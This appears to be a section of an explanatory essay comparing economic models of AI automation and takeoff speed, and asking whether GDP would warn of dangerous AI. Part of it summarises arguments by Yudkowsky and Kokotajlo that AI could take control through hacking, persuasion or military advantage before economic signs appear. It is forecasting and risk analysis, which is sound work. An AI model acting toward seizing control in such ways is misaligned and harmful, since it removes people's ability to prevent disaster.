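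Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Asked when AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees as well as a skilled professional, 19% said it already could, 52% expected it by 2030, and 32% said it never would. All 15 businesses in MMM-Bench lost money, which suggests that the 19% were too optimistic, at least about businesses that still have to find customers.

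### The models compared

| Model | What machines take over | What holds growth back | Weight shortly before full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, with many job types | Jobs, starting where people's advantage is smallest | Computer prices and diminishing returns | Machines earn about a quarter of output |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI in 20 years | Tasks, from least to most computing | Too little capital, and the remaining human tasks | Capital earns most income, perhaps over 80% |
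| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, as effective compute grows | Computing power and physical capital | No income share, but AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks three years before it can do all of them |
| Jones and Tonetti, baseline | Tasks in production and research | The tasks that still need people | Capital earns about 37%, within its range since 1950 |
| Restrepo | All bottleneck work | Computing power, or knowledge of how to automate | Small until late if knowledge is scarce, and growing steadily if computing is |
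| Korinek and colleagues | Cognitive tasks only, to 2030 | Slow adoption, physical tasks and the supply of capital | Not reached; AI does 4% to 30% of work in 2030 |

Hanson's figure is lower than Korinek and Suh's largely because he counts factories and other ordinary capital separately. Korinek and Suh disagree more deeply with Jones and Tonetti, over whether AI's work gets cheaper faster than AI takes on new tasks. The rapid fall in the cost of a fixed level of AI performance suggests a small share for AI. But if buyers keep switching to newer and more expensive models, AI's income could grow even as prices fall.

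### Will the economy give any warning?

People who study AI risk have long argued about whether these effects would come before or after AI becomes dangerous. In a 2018 blog post, Paul Christiano predicted a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over an eight-year period before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9% a year, and doubling in four means about 19%, so an economic boom would be obvious well before the most extreme changes.

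Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still very useful, and companies will pay for it. Two versions of Hanson's growth model show how much this intermediate stage matters. With a single kind of labour, growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% with no intermediate stage. With many kinds of jobs, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters over four years, while output more than doubles.

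The *Takeoff speeds report* measures the same thing by comparing each doubling time with the next. Before the First World War, the world economy's doubling time fell from 539 years to 223, then 83, then 33, so each doubling took between a third and a half as long as the last. In 2017, Christiano's best guess was that AI would halve the doubling time at each step. Davidson expects it to fall to a third or a quarter of its previous length in a couple of steps, which would leave less time to react.

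Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a written debate with Christiano in 2021, doubted that there would be any boom before AI could take control. He expected regulation and inertia to keep useful systems out of most of the economy. An AI that could design houses cheaply, for example, would still have to wait for planning permission. On this view, AI's economic share stays small until late and is a poor measure of its abilities.

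Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for housing, medicine and other heavily regulated industries, and much weaker for software. No regulator had to approve Anthropic handing most of its coding to Claude. Heavily regulated industries limit total GDP growth more than they limit AI-run firms, which can start in industries that are open to them.

Daniel Kokotajlo objects in *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020) that GDP could be a poor warning sign even if Christiano is right about growth. He argues that the most important date is when people can no longer prevent a disaster, and that AI could bring this about through hacking, persuasion or military advantage while GDP still looked normal. The *Takeoff speeds report* accepts that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

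Jones expects slow growth but comes to a similar conclusion about risk. In the abstract of his 2026 essay, he argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly all of them must be removed before growth can accelerate, but that the harms may come sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to cause them. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system. If Kokotajlo and Jones are right, AI could be dangerous even if AI-run firms and households remain a small part of the economy until it reaches human level.

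### The data so far

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of about 200. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists 2025 estimates ranging from an extra 0.15 percentage points a year, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, to 30 points, from Epoch AI. The OECD's range was 0.4 to 1.3 points. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) supports the low estimates, based on Jones's essay.

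Total output so far seems to match the low estimates. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, partly because most of the money goes on imports. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The 0.3% measures spending on AI's equipment, not what AI produces, so it could be high even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

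Korinek and colleagues assume that AI raises productivity by about 30% to 45%, in logarithms, on the 1.4% of work that uses it. That implies a total gain from AI of roughly 0.4% to 0.6%, which would be hard to see in national statistics if it built up over two or three years. Furman's observation therefore fits all three of their scenarios, which barely differ until after 2027. It fits Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation less well, because growth there starts at 4.2% a year instead of the usual 2%.

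AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than some forecasters expected. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

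That is still only about 0.08% of world output, and nearly all of it comes from customers run by people. But it suggests that businesses are adopting AI faster than careful forecasters expected. In late 2025, 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite. Most used it for only a few tasks, so the share of work done with AI could rise several-fold even if no more firms adopted it.
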